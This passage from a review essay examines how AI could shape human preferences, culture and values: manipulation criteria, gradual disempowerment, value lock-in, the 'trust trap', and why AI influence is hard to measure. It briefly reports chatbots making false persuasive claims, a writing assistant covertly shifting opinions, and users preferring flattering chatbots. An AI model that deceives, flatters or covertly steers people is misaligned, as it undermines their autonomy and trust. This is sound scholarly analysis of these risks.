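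These simulated users were designed to be influenced by content, and Carroll and colleagues said that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The experiment on X comes closer to real life. X's algorithm changed whom people followed, but the experiment did not test whether the algorithm made them easier to satisfy.

### Permissible change and manipulation

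If every design influences people somehow, the practical problem is to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation, using two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. For example, someone might be glad that a friend's enthusiasm led them to love opera, but angry to learn that hidden messages had done so.

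By these standards, influence is suspect if it bypasses a person's capacity to reflect, if the person cannot correctly understand where the new preference came from, or if it serves the influencer at the person's expense. Learning and deliberate efforts to improve one's own character are acceptable. Behaviour shapes preferences, so a person who clicks on something every day may come to like it. For this reason, Franklin and colleagues reject the common defence that behavioural design changes only what people do.

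Some of the earlier cases are fairly easy to classify by these criteria. A slot machine that presents losses as wins misleads the player for the operator's benefit. The biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions without most of them noticing. The chatbots in the election experiments argued openly with people who knew the chatbots' purpose, which counts in their favour, but they also made false claims, which counts against them. Brazilian novelas are harder to classify. Viewers chose to watch and could think about what they saw, but few would have known that some writers hoped to change their views on women's freedom.

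Franklin and colleagues offer criteria, not a formal test. An AI system could also change users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. After a year of using a companion app that praises solitude, a user may approve both of being alone and of how they came to like it. Requiring consent beforehand would let users block their own growth, but relying on their approval afterwards would favour whichever influence was most effective.

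*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) instead considers the reasons for a change. On one account it discusses, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission that the person can recognise. A man who used to prize blunt honesty, and now prizes honesty with tact, can say what his old value left out. A list of his preferences cannot capture this, because it records only what he prefers, not why. The approach would identify many cases in which values merely drifted, but it offers less protection against chatbots, because they are very good at supplying reasons.

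There is no realistic way to leave people's preferences alone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they act, use tools and answer questions. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, for example when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking.

### Culture without human participants

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger distinct from AI's influence on people. It argues that AI could make people unnecessary to the economy, the state and culture (beliefs, practices, values, art and media).

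One view of culture treats ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, so customs that helped people, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because their hosts prospered. Harmful customs could spread too, but the damage was limited because a community ruined by a custom would lose out to others, and the custom would disappear with it.

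Earlier technologies left culture dependent on people. The printing press changed how culture spreads and the video camera changed how people make it, but people still had to write, film, watch and care about the results. AI could eventually take over each of these roles. It could write songs and stories, choose which ones to pass on, and make up a growing share of the audience. Ideas would then succeed partly because they are easy for AI systems to process and repeat, whether or not they benefit people. They could also change too fast for people to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the caution most people have learned to apply to spam.

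An early example of a personality spreading between AI models is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the articles became training data. Models from other companies could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

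Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture thrives but has little influence, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. In the worst outcome they describe, an ideology hostile to people could persist without any human believers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) restates the argument and adds that people might no longer recognise that AI had displaced them.

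The precedents support part of this, since every technology described so far needed people's cooperation. RTLM needed men who would join the militias, Globo needed writers and viewers, and cigarette companies needed smokers. When enough people refused to smoke or to tolerate smoke, the industry had no other customers.

But the same cases suggest that dependence on human hosts was never much of a safeguard. Smoking could kill people for generations because most of its victims lived long enough to have children and introduce others to the habit. Plough societies restricted women for many generations and prospered. A harmful custom can last indefinitely if its hosts can still pass it on. Smoking declined because people measured the harm, argued about it and changed the law, not because communities of smokers collapsed.

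Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard was imperfect and that people can also guide culture deliberately, for example through criticism and education. The cases here suggest that this deliberate guidance mattered more than the safeguard. Their argument about power may therefore be their strongest. Tobacco companies used their money to resist regulation for decades, but they eventually lost to citizens whose work and taxes the state needed. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

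Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. In Jedlička's view it describes a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Sports betting provoked this kind of reaction, with disapproval growing fastest among the young men who bet most. Opposition can fail or arrive late, so the objection is a reason to think the outcome is less predictable, but not that it will be good.

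The change would be gradual. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. At that stage, people would still matter as carriers of culture, but the culture of those who delegate most to AI might spread fastest.

### Values fixed in place

AI could also stop values from changing. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes "lock-in" as a state in which important aspects of the world stay fixed for an extremely long time. One example would be a totalitarian regime that AI makes very hard to overthrow.

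One argument is that competition has so far influenced the future more than anyone's deliberate choice. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for more than 200 years, which helped to preserve a social order led by the samurai. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced them to take up firearms again. Advanced AI could weaken this pressure by helping rival powers to cooperate. People could then choose their future more freely, but those making the choice could also entrench their own values without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

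Lock-in could also happen without any plan. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn again from what those users write. In a simple invented version, a model's answers always match the average opinion of its users, and each user moves a tenth of the way towards that average every year. The differences between people shrink by 10 percent a year, so after seven years they are less than half as large (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). The average itself never changes, so a survey that reported only averages would not detect the effect.

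Real users also have new experiences, argue with one another and consult different models, so their opinions might become less diverse without becoming identical. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* presents evidence from real use that a feedback loop between users and models reinforces people's beliefs, but it is still unclear how this loop interacts with forces that keep opinions diverse.

A feedback loop can also keep one person's preferences from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap", in which an assistant that closely matches its user's preferences wins the user's trust. The user then relies on it more, which gives it more influence to reinforce the preferences it learned in the past. A woman who told her assistant at 25 that she cared only about her career might still be getting advice on that basis at 35, and might find it persuasive.

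Companies replace their models often, which should make it harder for one set of values to persist. But Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a system on a person's current preferences does not help if the system has already entrenched those preferences, because the person will ask for the same thing again.

Values have lasted for centuries without AI. Protestantism did once it had churches and schools, and so did the norms of societies that farmed with ploughs. Those norms weakened partly because people met others who lived differently. If the whole world took its advice from a few similar AI models, such meetings might change people less.

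### The case for continuity

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the view that AI is a new kind of agent. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of writing, and loses detail as it does so. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

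On this view, AI's effects could still be large, since print and markets transformed societies. People worried then, as they do now, about misinformation, uniformity and concentrated power. The sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would make life deadeningly uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues see both possibilities in AI. Models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which could push culture towards the average, but designers could also build groups of models that argue from different perspectives.

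Institutions eventually moderated the effects of earlier technologies. Print got editors, peer review and libel laws, and banking got deposit insurance. These safeguards appeared only because people worked for them over a long time.

They wrote in March 2025 that systems able to form new goals and revise their own picture of the world were still very far off. That view has held up poorly, since models now carry out long tasks as agents and have solved mathematical problems that people could not. These abilities also weaken the claim that models only rearrange what people already know, though models still learn from human writing and their influence still depends on institutions.

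Makrehchi argues that writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet all caused upheaval, and that new norms and institutions eventually made each change governable. Makrehchi expects AI to follow this pattern in its typical effects, but not necessarily in its worst ones, and proposes watching whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years, which would suggest that AI resembles earlier technologies, or are overwhelmed within months, which would suggest that it differs.

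The historical record is less reassuring than it seems, because a great deal of harm can occur before a society eventually adapts, as happened with smoking. The sample is also biased, because only societies that survived their transitions can draw lessons from them.

People's resistance to persuasion is a stronger reason for calm. Most of a chatbot's effect on political opinions fades within months, and the effect is smaller when voters already know the candidates well. Some Indian viewers of serials sided with the traditional characters, and Nazi broadcasts seem to have reduced hostility in cities with a tolerant past. But this evidence concerns messages that people could recognise and reject. It is less relevant to advice people have asked for, or to a system that acts without making an argument.

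AI might help people change their values for better reasons. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss a "Socratic" role, in which a system supplies evidence, clarifies concepts, tests arguments and points out a user's biases, but leaves the conclusion to the user. Edelman and colleagues describe a method that already works somewhat like this. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in such a choice, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. People who would have offered opposing slogans may find they care about the same things, such as kindness or the girl's ability to think for herself.

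No earlier technology could do this for millions of people at once. But an interviewer can also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish preferences users would have stated on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. Commercial incentives are also an obstacle, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that told them they were right.

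### Nobody left to compare with

AI has influenced someone's values if those values would have developed differently without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, comparing a person's preferences under a system with how they would have evolved if the system had done nothing. They admit that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. Researchers studying German television and Facebook's early years could estimate it from people who did not have the technology yet, but no such group will exist once nearly everyone uses AI.

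The persuasion rate becomes unreliable when nearly everyone in both groups uses a technology, because its formula divides by the difference in exposure between the groups. Suppose 95 percent of people in one region use chatbots and 93 percent in another, a difference of 0.02. Suppose the regions also differ by half a percentage point in some opinion, for reasons unrelated to AI. Dividing 0.005 by 0.02 gives 0.25, so chatbots would appear to have changed the minds of a quarter of the extra users. If everyone in both regions uses chatbots, the difference in exposure is zero and the rate is undefined.

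Counting non-users as unexposed would not solve the problem, because AI can affect them indirectly. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may read articles that one helped to write, receive messages that one drafted, and work for a manager who consults one every morning. *The social consequences of AI delegation* makes the related point that models may shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as "human" data.

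Researchers can still pay people to stop using AI for a month, or randomly assign them to different models. These experiments would detect some effects, but people who stopped would still be exposed to AI indirectly, and comparing two models would miss any effects they share. Researchers can also compare new surveys of people's values with surveys from before ChatGPT's release. This would show how far values have moved, but not how much of the change AI caused.
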